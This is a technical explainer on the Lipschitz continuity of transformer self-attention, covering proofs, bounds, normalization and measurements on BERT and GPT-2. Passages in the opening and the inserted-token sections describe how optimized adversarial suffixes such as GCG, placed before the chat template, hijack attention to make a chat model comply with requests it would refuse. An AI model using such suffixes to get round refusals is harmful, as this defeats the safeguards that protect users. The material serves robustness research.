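# Lipschitz properties of self-attention and the sensitivity of transformers to inserted tokens

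## Attention, inserted tokens and Lipschitz continuity

Self-attention is the part of a transformer, the neural network design behind most current large language models, that lets the computation at one word draw on other words in the text. In mathematical analysis, a function is Lipschitz continuous if some fixed number limits how fast its output can change as its input changes. Researchers apply this idea to self-attention because such a limit would rule out certain attacks on a model, but standard self-attention has no such limit.

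People often attack language models by adding text. For example, a short string at the end of a request can get a chat model to answer something it would otherwise refuse. One explanation, the attention-capture account, is that a few added tokens can take up most of the model's attention and so change the information that reaches the rest of the network. A rival explanation, the general smoothness account, doesn't depend on attention. Image classifiers without any attention layers are also easy to fool, and perhaps any steep function of many thousands of numbers would be. The question is which account better explains attacks on language models, though both could be partly right.

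### What an attention head computes

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, in a learned table. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for translation, with embeddings of 512 numbers. Attention by itself ignores word order, so the transformer adds a vector encoding the token's position to each embedding.

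An attention head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices, which gives three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The match between the query at one position and the key at another determines how much the second token counts at the first position. The value is what the second token then contributes. With the token vectors as the rows of a matrix $X$, the whole head is

$$\text{Attention}(X)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V,\qquad Q=XW_Q,\quad K=XW_K,\quad V=XW_V,$$

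where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a query or key. Each entry of the matrix inside the softmax is an attention score, the dot product of one query and one key divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$. The division is there because dot products of long vectors tend to be large. If the entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance $d_k$, and dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ brings the variance back to 1.

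The softmax turns each row of scores $s_1,\dots,s_n$ into attention weights:

$$w_j=\frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{s_1}+\dots+e^{s_n}}.$$

The weights are positive and sum to 1, so the head's output at a position is a weighted average of the value vectors.

Suppose one head's query at the last of three tokens is (1, 1, 1, 1). Then $d_k=4$, and the head divides each dot product by 2.

| Token | Key | Dot product | Score | $e^{\text{score}}$ | Weight | Value |
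|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | (0, 1) |
| 3 | (1, −1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | (1, 1) |

The exponentials add up to 11.11, and each token's weight is its exponential divided by that total. The output is 0.665 × (1, 0) + 0.245 × (0, 1) + 0.090 × (1, 1), or about (0.755, 0.335). The weights depend only on the differences between scores. A token that scores one point higher than another gets $e$ (about 2.7) times as much weight, and a token that scores five points higher gets about 148 times as much.

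An attention layer runs several heads in parallel, each with its own matrices. The original base model uses eight per layer. Models that write text one token at a time also apply a causal mask, which sets the score of every later token to minus infinity before the softmax. Since $e^{-\infty}=0$, those tokens get no weight, and each position depends only on itself and earlier positions. In the example, the mask would hide the third token from the second but change nothing for the third.

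An attention layer adds its output to a running vector at each position, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. It also shows that the heads in a layer work independently and that each adds its own term to that sum. The feed-forward layers between attention layers process each position separately, so attention is the only component that carries information from one token to another.

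Layer normalization keeps the numbers in a workable range by subtracting the mean of a vector's entries, dividing by their standard deviation, and then applying a learned scale and shift. Vaswani and colleagues put this step after each addition to the residual stream, while the models that Elhage and colleagues discuss have it at the start of each layer. Normalizing at the start limits the length of the vectors that reach an attention head, however large the residual stream has grown.

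### Lipschitz constants, global and local

A function $f$ is Lipschitz if there is a number $L$ such that, for every pair of inputs,

$$\lVert f(x)-f(x')\rVert\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert .$$

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. The Lipschitz constant is the smallest $L$ that works, which is the largest ratio of output change to input change. Its value depends on the inputs considered. The global Lipschitz constant covers all inputs, while the local Lipschitz constant at a particular input covers only very small changes around it.

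In *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021) use two functions to illustrate the difference between having a global Lipschitz constant and lacking one. The function tanh is steepest at zero, where its slope is 1, so its global constant is 1. The exponential function has slope $e^x$, which is 1 at zero, about 22,000 at $x=10$, and grows without limit, so it has no global constant. It does have a local constant at every point, and its Lipschitz constant over the interval from 0 to 3 is about 20. Attention, like the exponential, has a finite Lipschitz constant over any bounded set of inputs.

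For functions with many inputs and outputs, the slope becomes a matrix, the Jacobian. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which output $i$ changes with input $j$. Multiplying the Jacobian at $x$ by a tiny change in $x$ gives approximately the resulting change in the output. The norm of the Jacobian, which is the largest factor by which it can stretch any vector, equals the local Lipschitz constant. The global constant is the largest such norm over all inputs, and if the norms grow without limit, there is no global constant. For an attention layer whose input is 1,000 tokens of 512 numbers each, the Jacobian has 512,000 rows and 512,000 columns.

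When one function feeds into another, the Lipschitz constant of the composition is at most the product of their constants. The constant of a layer that multiplies by a matrix is the matrix's largest singular value, and the common activation functions all have small constants. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, list 1 for tanh and for ReLU, the function that sets negative numbers to zero. For softmax they prove a constant of ½, correcting the value of 1 in some earlier work. So a network made only of such parts has a finite global constant, although the product of the layers' constants can be far larger than the true value.

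Kim and colleagues proved that self-attention has no finite global Lipschitz constant. Softmax has one, but attention does not inherit it because the scores that go into the softmax are products of the input with itself. Layer normalization also has no finite global constant. Its Jacobian contains a factor of one over the standard deviation, as Luo and colleagues point out, and this factor grows without limit as a vector's entries approach one another.

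### From a margin to a guaranteed radius

The practical appeal of a known Lipschitz constant is a short argument about classifiers. A classifier computes a number for each class and picks the class with the largest. The margin is the lead of the winner over the runner-up. Suppose the function that computes these numbers has Lipschitz constant $L$, and an attacker moves the input by a distance $r$. The vector of outputs then moves by at most $Lr$. The worst case for the winner is that its own number falls while the runner-up's rises by the same amount. If each changes by $a$, the output vector has moved by $\sqrt{2}\,a$ and the lead has shrunk by $2a$, so a movement of $Lr$ can cut the lead by at most $\sqrt{2}\,Lr$. The prediction therefore cannot change as long as

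$$r<\frac{\text{margin}}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

No attack, known or unknown, works inside this radius, and computing the radius takes only one run of the model.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with built-in Lipschitz limits, compares two image classifiers on one small photograph. The first, an ordinary ResNet-56, has a margin of 10.2 but loses all of it within a distance of about 0.07. The second, whose design fixes its Lipschitz constant at 1, has a guaranteed radius of about 0.24, which corresponds to a margin of only about 0.34 by the formula above. The second model's margin is about thirty times smaller, yet its prediction is still safe at more than three times the distance at which the first model fails, so a margin on its own is no evidence of robustness.

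A small Lipschitz constant guarantees that nearby attacks fail, but a huge constant, or none at all, does not show that they succeed. The global constant depends on the steepest point in the input space, which real text may never come near. The guarantee also does not cover correctness, since a model that is confidently wrong at some input stays wrong throughout the radius.

### Moving a token and inserting one

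All of this assumes that one can measure the distance between two inputs. A sequence of tokens can be changed in two quite different ways, and the usual definition covers only one.

The first way to change the input is to move an existing token's vector. The matrix $X$ still has $n$ rows, one per token, but one row now holds different numbers. Subtracting the old matrix from the new one gives the size of the change. Replacing one word with another is also a move, though a long one, because the embedding table holds only finitely many vectors.

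The second way to change the input is to insert a token. The matrix then has $n+1$ rows, so the original $n$-row matrix can't be subtracted from it, and the ratio in the definition of the Lipschitz constant is undefined. Kim and colleagues, like most people who study the Lipschitz constant of attention, treat attention as a function on sequences of one fixed length, so their results apply only to moves.

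Padding the shorter sequence with a row of zeros and treating the insertion as a move away from zero does not get around this for attention, because a key of all zeros gets a score of 0, which is an ordinary score. Placing such a token in front of the three in the example gives it a weight of 0.083 at the last position and lowers the weight of the original first token from 0.665 to 0.610. An absent token has a score of minus infinity, which no finite vector produces for every query.

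*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) instead measures the distance between two texts by the number of characters that must be replaced, inserted or deleted to turn one into the other. A Lipschitz constant then limits how much each edit can change the margin, and dividing the margin by this constant gives a number of edits that cannot change the prediction. On a standard set of news articles, the paper's classifier was both correct and provably stable under any single edit for 38.80% of the texts, and under any two edits for 13.93%. The method covers convolutional classifiers, which slide a small window along the text, but not transformers.

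*Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) instead studies a modified transformer whose token vectors stay within a bounded region. It treats the tokens as a distribution of mass over that region and uses the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement of mass that turns one distribution into another. If every token carries an equal share, a token inserted into a text of $n$ tokens holds $1/(n+1)$ of the mass, so in a long text the insertion is a very small change. Under edit distance, the same insertion counts as one edit regardless of the text's length. A Lipschitz constant for one of these distances does not carry over to the other, and it is not obvious which distance better matches what an attacker finds easy.

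Most of these attacks insert tokens. An adversarial suffix is a short, usually meaningless string that an attacker finds by automatic optimization and appends to a request to change the model's response. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) studies GCG, a widely used method that searches for strings that make the model likely to open its reply with words of agreement. The string goes between the request and the chat template tokens, the fixed markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply.

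Under the causal mask, the request tokens cannot attend to the suffix that follows them, so their vectors are the same at every layer with or without it. The suffix can affect only the positions after it, which hold the template tokens and then the reply. The template tokens are present in both cases, so one can compare their vectors with and without the suffix. After the first attention layer, part of the suffix's effect is a shift in these existing vectors, and ordinary Lipschitz constants apply to that part. They do not cover the rest, because the suffix tokens stay in the sequence and every later attention layer can give them weight again.

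## Why dot-product self-attention has no global Lipschitz constant

Researchers call standard attention dot-product self-attention because it computes its scores as dot products, unlike variants with other scoring rules. Kim and colleagues proved that it has no global Lipschitz constant by finding inputs that make its derivative arbitrarily large. The proof is short when each token is a single number instead of a vector, and this case contains the main idea.

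### The proof with one number per token

Let the tokens be numbers $x_1,\dots,x_n$. The three learned matrices are then numbers too. Set the value matrix to 1 and let $a$ be the product of the other two. The score of token $j$ at position $i$ is $a x_i x_j$, and the head's output there is

$$f_i=\sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j,\qquad w_{ij}=\frac{e^{a x_i x_j}}{\sum_m e^{a x_i x_m}}.$$

Now move $x_i$ slightly and see how fast its own output $f_i$ changes. The derivative is

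$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x_i}=a\,\mathrm{Var}_i+a\,w_{ii}\,x_i\,(x_i-f_i)+w_{ii},\qquad \mathrm{Var}_i=\sum_j w_{ij}x_j^2-f_i^2 .$$

$\mathrm{Var}_i$ is the variance of the inputs under the attention weights, where token $j$ has probability $w_{ij}$. If $a$ is positive, raising $x_i$ shifts weight from tokens with small values to tokens with large ones. A variance appears because the distance between two tokens has two effects: when they are further apart, weight moves between them faster, and each unit of weight moved changes the average more.

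Spreading the inputs out isn't enough to make this variance large, because the softmax then usually gives almost all the weight to one token, and a draw that nearly always picks the same token has almost no variance. Kim and colleagues avoid this by setting $x_i=0$. Every score at position $i$ is then 0, whatever the other tokens are, so each token gets a weight of $1/n$. The middle term disappears, and the derivative is $a$ times the ordinary variance of the inputs, plus $1/n$. Since the other tokens can take any values, both the variance and the size of the derivative are unbounded.

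The norm of a matrix is at least as large as the absolute value of any of its entries, so the norm of the Jacobian has no upper limit either. This is true for all $p$-norms, which are ways of measuring a vector's length that include the Euclidean norm and the max norm, the largest absolute value among the vector's entries.

Some models add a constant bias vector to each query and key. This generally doesn't make self-attention Lipschitz, because one can usually choose $x_i$ so that the query plus its bias is zero. A causal mask doesn't either, because the zero token can be placed last, where it can attend to all the others. A head with $a=0$ is an exception. Its scores are always zero, so its output is a plain average, which is Lipschitz. A layer with several heads outputs a linear combination of the heads' outputs, so if one head isn't Lipschitz, the layer isn't either, unless another head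 happens to cancel the unbounded part exactly.

Kim and colleagues show that the derivative of attention grows. Luo and colleagues give a different reason for the theorem: the known upper bounds on attention's Lipschitz constant grow with the size of the input and the number of tokens. Growing upper bounds are not enough on their own, because they might only mean that nobody has found a better bound.

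### A numerical example

For three tokens $x=(0,s,-s)$ with $a=1$, each token has a weight of $1/3$ at the first position, and the output there is 0. The variance of the tokens under these weights is $2s^2/3$, so the derivative of the first output with respect to the first token is $2s^2/3+1/3$.

| $s$ | Derivative at $x_1=0$ | Output after moving $x_1$ to 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 67 | 0.67 |
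| 100 | 6,667 | 57.5 |

At $s=100$, a move of 0.01 changes the scores from (0, 0, 0) to about (0, 1, −1). This changes the weights from a third each to 0.245, 0.665 and 0.090, and the output rises from 0 to more than half of the largest input.

The softmax has a Lipschitz constant of ½, so it is not the reason self-attention lacks a global one. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) proves that the constant is the same in every $p$-norm. The softmax is steepest when two tokens share nearly all the weight equally. In the example, the scores change by a distance of 1.41, which is 141 times the original move. The softmax shrinks that to a change of 0.42 in the weights, and multiplying the weights by values of 100 and −100 then enlarges the change by a factor of 137.

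The derivative grows because the keys are large before the softmax and the values are large after it, and either alone would be enough. In a head with longer vectors, keys and values can differ. With keys of 100 and −100 but values of only 1 and −1, the derivative with respect to the query would still be about 67, and it would grow in proportion to the keys instead of their square.

The steep stretch is very short, though. At $s=100$, the derivative falls from 6,667 at $x_1=0$ to about 68 at $x_1=0.05$ and less than 0.5 at $x_1=0.1$. The output is an average of the inputs, so it cannot exceed 100, and it already reaches 99 at $x_1=0.05$. As $s$ grows, the jump's height grows in proportion to $s$ and its width shrinks in proportion to $1/s$, so the slope grows like $s^2$.

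Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, give a version of this example with vectors, in which one token is at zero and the rest are split between two opposite points at distance $R$. They found numerically that the local Lipschitz constant grows like $R^2$. But they also proved that for almost every input, if all the tokens are multiplied by a larger and larger number, one token at each position ends up with nearly all the weight, and the local Lipschitz constant levels off at no more than $\sqrt n$ times the norm of the value matrix. The exceptions are inputs where two or more tokens tie for the highest score at some position, as all of them do when the query is zero, and these inputs have zero volume.

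However, the derivative is also large at inputs close to an exception. At $s=100$, it is above 68 for every $x_1$ within 0.05 of zero. Castin and colleagues also call the limiting case oversimplified, because attention in real models usually gives some weight to several tokens at a given position.

### The Jacobian for vectors

With vectors, the same calculation gives a matrix for each pair of positions. Write $q_i$, $k_j$ and $v_j$ for the queries, keys and values, and $o_i$ for the head's output at position $i$. The effect of a small change in token $j$'s vector on the output at position $i$ is

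$$\frac{\partial o_i}{\partial x_j}=\underbrace{\frac{w_{ij}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\,(v_j-o_i)\,q_i^{\top}W_K^{\top}}_{\text{key term}}+\underbrace{w_{ij}\,W_V^{\top}}_{\text{value term}}+\underbrace{\frac{\delta_{ij}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\sum_m w_{im}\,(v_m-o_i)\,k_m^{\top}W_Q^{\top}}_{\text{query term}},$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i=j$ and 0 otherwise. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, credit Kim and colleagues with first deriving this Jacobian. Castin and colleagues write it as three separate sums, and show that a causal mask leaves the same three terms, with each sum stopping at position $i$.

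The key term describes how changing token $j$'s vector changes its attention weight. The change alters the token's key, and therefore its score at position $i$. If the token gains weight, the output moves from the current average $o_i$ toward the token's value $v_j$. This effect is large when the query has a large norm and $v_j$ is far from $o_i$.

With the attention weights held fixed, a change in token $j$'s value changes the average in proportion to that token's weight. No weight exceeds 1, so the norm of the value term can't exceed the norm of $W_V$.

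The query term appears only when $i=j$. Moving a token changes its query, which changes all the scores used to compute its output. The sum in this term is the covariance between values and keys under the attention weights. When each token is a single number, it reduces to the variance in the proof. The proof therefore shows that a token's output can be extremely sensitive to the token's own vector.

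An attacker usually controls some tokens and wants to change the output at others, so the key and value terms matter more. Both contain the factor $w_{ij}$, so moving a token slightly has almost no effect at a position where it has almost no weight, unless the query or the values are enormous. A large move can have a larger effect because it can give the token a high score.

When each token is a single number, the influence of other tokens on a token's output is bounded for any fixed sequence length. The key term in that influence is the other token's attention weight times the gap between its score and the weighted average score. A token that scores far below the average has a tiny weight, and one that scores far above the others takes nearly all the weight, which pulls the average close to its own score. For $n \geq 2$ tokens, the absolute value of the product is at most $\log n$.

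That limit disappears when tokens are vectors. Suppose each token has three entries, and the head uses the first as the query, the second as the key and the third as the value. Let the tokens be (100, 0, 0), (0, 0, 100) and (0, 0, −100). At the first position, all scores are 0 and the output is 0. If the second token's key rises from 0 to 0.01, its score at the first position becomes 1, its weight rises from 0.333 to 0.576, and the output rises to 36.4. The derivative of the output with respect to that key is 3,333 at 0, and it grows without limit as the query and the values grow. So dot-product attention can be arbitrarily sensitive to other tokens too, although the proof doesn't depend on this.

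### L2 self-attention

Kim and colleagues also designed a version of attention that does have a Lipschitz constant for each sequence length. They call it L2 self-attention, and it scores a token by the squared distance between query and key:

$$\text{score}_{ij}=-\frac{\lVert q_i-k_j\rVert^2}{\sqrt{d_k}} .$$

Expanding the square gives $2q_i\cdot k_j-\lVert q_i\rVert^2-\lVert k_j\rVert^2$ in the numerator. For a given query $q_i$, the $\lVert q_i\rVert^2$ term is the same for every key, so it cancels in the softmax. This leaves twice the dot product minus the squared norm of the key. A zero query therefore no longer gives all tokens equal weight, because tokens whose keys have larger norms get less.

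In the example with tokens $(0,s,-s)$ and query and key matrices both equal to 1, the scores at the first position become 0, $-s^2$ and $-s^2$. The derivative is 1.42 at $s=1$ and almost exactly 1 at $s=10$ and $s=100$, where dot-product attention gave 67 and 6,667. The distant tokens' values still grow with $s$, but their weights shrink like $e^{-s^2}$, much faster than $s^2$ grows.

This works only if the query and key matrices are tied, meaning they are the same. A token's query then equals its own key, so its distance to itself is 0 and it always gets the highest possible score. Any distant token scores lower. Without tying, a token's query can be far from every key, including its own, and two distant tokens can again share the highest score.

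For instance, let each token $x$ have query $2x$ and key $x$, and take two tokens, $s$ and $3s$. The first token's query is $2s$, which is at distance $s$ from both keys, so each token gets half the weight. The derivative of the first output with respect to the second token is $\tfrac12-s^2$, or about −10,000 at $s=100$. Kim and colleagues prove more generally that L2 attention has no global Lipschitz constant if the query and key matrices differ and the key matrix has full rank.

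Tying forces the score between two tokens to be the same in both directions, and Kim and colleagues found that it made a small language model slightly worse. *LipsFormer* (2023) avoids tying by using the cosine of the angle between query and key as the score. It adds a small number to keep the calculation valid for very short vectors.

Even with tied matrices, the Lipschitz constant of L2 attention can depend on the context length. One distant token can't compete with a token's attention to itself, but a thousand tokens at the same distance can do so together. Kim and colleagues calculate how far this can go. With distances scaled so that the weights are proportional to $e^{-\text{distance}^2}$, the variance under the attention weights is at most the number $c$ that solves

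$$c\,e^{\,c+1}=n-1 .$$

The value of $c$ is about 0.46 for three tokens, 4.4 for a thousand, and 10.5 for a million. It grows slightly more slowly than $\log n$.

From this they derive an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant that grows like $\log n$ in the max norm, multiplied by norms of the learned matrices. The bound requires each head to also multiply its output by $W_QW_Q^{\top}/\sqrt{d_k}$, which does little harm because more learned matrices follow. The bound still holds under a causal mask, because each token can attend to itself. To check the bound, they searched for the inputs where the function is steepest, at lengths from 100 to 1,000 with one number per token. The steepness they found was lower than the bound but grew at nearly the same rate.

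In the Euclidean norm the bound grows like $\sqrt n\,\log n$. The extra $\sqrt n$ appears because the proof bounds the response at each position separately, then combines the $n$ bounds as if a single input change could be the worst case for every position at once. That assumption may be too pessimistic. A similar search in the Euclidean norm suggested growth closer to $\log n$, but the search was harder and its results varied more.

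### Limits of the theorem

The theorem needs inputs of unlimited size, but normalization in a real transformer keeps the inputs to attention within a bounded set, where attention's Lipschitz constant is finite. In practice, layer normalization adds a small positive number to the variance, and Kim and colleagues show that this gives it a finite global constant, which it would otherwise lack. Normalization followed by dot-product attention therefore has a global Lipschitz constant. That constant could still be very large, and Kim and colleagues point out that knowing a function is Lipschitz is little help without a good estimate of the constant.

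The theorem holds for random matrices as well as learned ones, so it can't explain why one model is easier to attack than another. Kim and colleagues tested a trained attention layer by repeatedly adjusting its input to increase the norm of the Jacobian, and the norm kept rising. But they searched over input vectors, which does not establish that ordinary text produces similar ones.

The theorem also does not cover inserted tokens, because $n$ stays fixed in the proof. Yudin and colleagues write only that the lack of a global constant "may theoretically" cause poor robustness to attacks. That caution seems right, because a large derivative means that some small change to the input greatly changes one head's output, but an attacker needs a change that real tokens can produce and that alters the model's final answer in a particular way.

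## How steep attention is on the inputs a trained model receives

In a trained transformer, normalization limits the length of the vectors that enter attention. It comes before every attention layer except the first one in the original design, whose inputs are also bounded because they come from a finite table. Layer normalization scales any vector of $d$ entries to length $\sqrt d$, then applies a learned scale and shift that are fixed after training. As Castin and colleagues point out, every vector that enters attention therefore lies within some distance $R$ of zero, and $R$ depends only on the learned parameters. RMSNorm, a simpler version common in recent language models, limits the length in the same way, but divides by the root mean square of the entries without subtracting their mean.

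Attention therefore has a finite Lipschitz constant for any fixed number of tokens. *A Nonlinear Singular Value Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) extends this result to cross-attention, in which the queries come from one sequence and the keys and values from another. The remaining question is how large the constant is.

### Normalization can be steep too

Normalization keeps its outputs in a ball, but it can magnify small changes in its inputs. The Jacobian of RMSNorm removes any change along the input vector's own direction and divides the rest by the vector's root mean square. The output is therefore very sensitive to changes in short vectors. In layer normalization, the same is true of vectors with nearly equal entries. The small constant $\varepsilon$ that models add before taking the root caps the magnification at $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$ times the learned scale, or about 316 times the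 scale if $\varepsilon$ is $10^{-5}$.

Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical stability analysis of large language models*, measure each change relative to the length of the vector. By this measure, a small change of 0.01% in the input to RMSNorm changes the output by at most 0.01% if the learned scale is the same for every entry. Layer normalization can amplify the change because it subtracts the mean first. If all entries of a vector lie near 10, with a standard deviation of 0.1, subtracting the mean leaves about a hundredth of the vector's length, so a change of 0.01% in the input can change the output by 1%.

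As Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) point out in *Chaos in reason*, normalization can also shrink a change to a vector. If an earlier layer has enlarged both the vector and the change by some factor, the next normalization shrinks the change by the same factor.

### An upper bound that grows like $\sqrt n$

Write $A=W_QW_K^{\top}/\sqrt{d_k}$, so that the score between two token vectors is $x_iAx_j^{\top}$. For $n$ tokens in a ball of radius $R$, Castin and colleagues prove that the Lipschitz constant of one head is at most

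$$\sqrt3\,\lVert W_V\rVert\,\sqrt{\lVert A\rVert^2R^4(n+1)+n}.$$

Their theorem for attention without a mask has $4n+1$ in place of $n+1$, but the proof gives the smaller number.

The proof bounds the three terms of the Jacobian separately. The bounds below are for a small change to the tokens with total length 1, and they omit the factor $\lVert W_V\rVert$, which multiplies every term. The value term is at most 1 at each position, because the output there averages the changes. The query term is at most $\lVert A\rVert R^2$ times the change in that position's own vector, because the variance of points in a ball of radius $R$ is at most $R^2$. The key term is at most $\lVert A\rVert R^2$. A change to one token can affect every position through its key and value, but only its own position through its query. The sum of squared responses over all positions therefore counts the key and value terms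 $n$ times and the query term once.

The same steps show that the response at any single position is at most $\lVert W_V\rVert(1+2\lVert A\rVert R^2)$, which doesn't depend on $n$. The $\sqrt n$ appears because the norm adds up the responses at all positions. Yudin and colleagues prove a variant of the bound that is exactly $\sqrt n$ times the single-position bound. The difference matters for attacks because a language model predicts the next token from the vector at the last position, and within one layer, changes in the output at other positions don't add to the change there.

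With $\lVert A\rVert R^2=100$ and 100 tokens, the bound is about 1,740 times $\lVert W_V\rVert$ for the whole output and 201 times $\lVert W_V\rVert$ for one position. An older bound by Hu and colleagues, which Luo and colleagues list beside this one, contains the factor $n(n+1)$, which is 10,100 for 100 tokens.

### One token against all the others

Castin and colleagues also construct inputs whose local Lipschitz constant really does grow like $\sqrt n$. One token has the vector $Ru$, and the other $n-1$ tokens all have the opposite vector, $-Ru$. The direction $u$ is an eigenvector of $A$, a direction that $A$ only rescales, and here the scaling factor is a negative number, $-\gamma$. At every position in the crowd, the lone token then scores $R^2\gamma$ and each member of the crowd scores $-R^2\gamma$. The lone token gets $e^{2R^2\gamma}$ times as much weight as any other token, so its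 weight is

$$w=\frac{1}{1+(n-1)e^{-2R^2\gamma}}.$$

Now move the lone token slightly along $u$. If the value matrix is the identity, the output at each crowd position moves $w\,(1+2(1-w)R^2\gamma)$ times as far. Since $n-1$ positions respond in the same way, the total response is $\sqrt{n-1}$ times that. For $R^2\gamma=5$ the formula gives these values:

| Tokens | Weight of the lone token | Response at each other position | Total response |
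|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0.995 | 1.04 | 10.4 |
| 1,001 | 0.957 | 1.37 | 43 |
| 22,027 | 0.500 | 3.00 | 445 |
| 1,000,001 | 0.022 | 0.23 | 232 |

When the lone token holds nearly all the attention weight, each output moves with it. Individual positions respond most when the lone token and the other tokens each hold about half the weight, because a small move then also shifts weight between them. When the other tokens are much more numerous, the lone token has little effect.

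If the positive eigenvalues of $A$ are the larger ones, a similar construction puts the other tokens at $Ru/2$, on the same side as the lone token, and $\gamma$ is one eighth of the largest eigenvalue.

As long as $n\le 1+e^{2R^2\gamma}$, the lone token has at least half the weight, and the Lipschitz constant over the ball is at least $\sqrt{n-1}/2$. Castin and colleagues estimate that $R^2\gamma$ is between 100 and 1,000 in the trained models BERT (2018), which reads a whole text at once, and GPT-2 (2019), which writes text. They plot the estimates only for BERT, using three heads in each layer and five 50-token extracts from *Alice in Wonderland*. At $R^2\gamma=100$, $n$ can be as large as about $10^{87}$, so even a large error in the estimate would make no practical difference.

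The upper and lower bounds grow at the same rate with $n$, but the lower bound lacks the factor $\lVert A\rVert R^2$. The gap narrows with the input that makes attention steep in the general proof, a zero query attending to tokens at two opposite points. This input still fits inside the ball, and the slope there is about $\lVert A\rVert R^2$. With 100 tokens, $\lVert A\rVert R^2=100$ and the identity as the value matrix, the worst case is therefore between about 100 and 1,740. A zero query doesn't require a vector of zeros, which normalization rarely outputs. A head in BERT computes each query of 64 numbers from a vector of 768, so many nonzero vectors have a zero query.

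### A bound without the context length

Castin and colleagues give another bound that holds for every number of tokens:

$$\lVert W_V\rVert\,(1+3\lVert A\rVert R^2)\,e^{2\lVert A\rVert R^2}.$$

This bound comes from treating the tokens as a distribution of mass and using the Wasserstein distance. At $\lVert A\rVert R^2=100$, it is about $10^{89}$ times $\lVert W_V\rVert$. For a million tokens, the bound that grows like $\sqrt n$ is about 170,000 times $\lVert W_V\rVert$, so it is more useful for any real context.

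Any bound that covers all lengths and all inputs in the ball must grow exponentially in $R^2$. When $R$ is large, the constant is about $\tfrac12\gamma R^2e^{\gamma R^2}$ at the length where the lone token has half the weight. Budzinskiy and colleagues derive smaller bounds on the local Lipschitz constant that also don't depend on length, and an even smaller one for vectors with one entry far larger than the rest.

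Most of these results also hold for causal attention, for which Castin and colleagues prove the same $\sqrt n$ and exponential bounds. The lone token now has to come first, because earlier positions can't attend to it.

The exponential bound for causal attention doesn't cover inserted tokens, even though it doesn't depend on $n$. Its distance only allows mass to move between tokens at the same position. Castin and colleagues set the distance to infinity when the positions of two sequences don't match, so a text and the same text with one more token are always infinitely far apart.

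### Measurements on BERT and GPT-2

Castin and colleagues measured the local Lipschitz constants of attention on real text in BERT, with and without a causal mask, and in GPT-2, with trained and with random weights. Each model has 12 attention layers with 12 heads per layer. The texts came from *Alice in Wonderland* and a collection of news articles. For every even length from 2 to 100 tokens, the researchers ran ten separate passages through the model, recorded the vectors just before one attention layer, and computed the norm of the whole layer's Jacobian at those vectors.

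At 100 tokens, this Jacobian is a 76,800 × 76,800 matrix. To find its norm without writing it out, they started with a random vector and repeatedly multiplied it by the Jacobian and its transpose. The vector gradually turns toward the direction that the layer stretches most, and the amount of stretching in that direction is the norm.

On real text, the norm grew roughly like $n^{1/4}$, with or without a mask. From 2 to 100 tokens, that is a factor of about 2.7, while $\sqrt n$ would give 7.1. Current context lengths are much longer than 100 tokens, and the trend may not hold at those lengths. If it did, attention would be about 5.6 times as steep at 100,000 tokens as at 100.

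The researchers then tried inputs with one token against all the others. For the two versions of BERT, they set $R$ to 15.5 and 21.5, close to the average vector length on real text. The norm grew like $\sqrt n$. Attention may be steeper at other inputs of that size, since a direct search by gradient ascent gave poor results.

GPT-2 with random weights needed much longer vectors to show the same growth. Castin and colleagues used $R=100$, although the untrained model's vectors on real text average only 27.7 in length, and they saw slower growth at smaller radii. $R^2\gamma$ is probably small in an untrained model, so the other tokens together outweigh the lone token even in short sequences. If so, training partly explains how steep attention can get on inputs of ordinary size.

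Trained GPT-2 was an exception, and its norm sometimes grew faster than $\sqrt n$. This is compatible with the theorem, which assumes a fixed $R$. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position, and the average length of its normalized vectors depended on the length of the passage. A larger $R$ raises the bound in proportion to $R^2$. Most recent models instead encode position by rotating the queries and keys, as Budzinskiy and colleagues describe. Rotation doesn't change a vector's length, so those models should not show this effect.

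### Which attention weights make a head steep

The bounds so far depend on the sizes of the vectors and matrices, but not on where the attention goes. Yudin and colleagues include the attention weights themselves. They prove that the local Lipschitz constant of a head is at most

$$\lVert W_V\rVert\left(\lVert P\rVert+2\lVert X\rVert^2\lVert A\rVert\max_i\lVert M(p_i)\rVert\right).$$

Here $P$ is the matrix of attention weights, $p_i$ is its row for position $i$, and $M(p_i)$ is the Jacobian of the softmax at that row. Yudin and colleagues show that the norm of $M(p_i)$, the steepness of the softmax there, is at most $p_{(1)}(1-p_{(1)}+p_{(2)})$, where $p_{(1)}$ and $p_{(2)}$ are the two largest weights in the row. In a large image classifier called ViT-L, this simple formula was off by only 3.5% on average. For a row of 100 tokens it gives:

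| Attention weights | Limit on the softmax's steepness |
|---|---|
| One token has all the weight | 0 |
| One token has 0.99, the others share the rest equally | 0.010 |
| One token has 0.5, the others share the rest equally | 0.253 |
| Two tokens have 0.5 each | 0.500 |
| All tokens have equal weight | 0.010 |

Attention is again steepest when two tokens split the weight evenly. Once one token has nearly all the weight, small changes in the scores barely affect it, so a token that has captured a head will keep it if the other tokens change only slightly.

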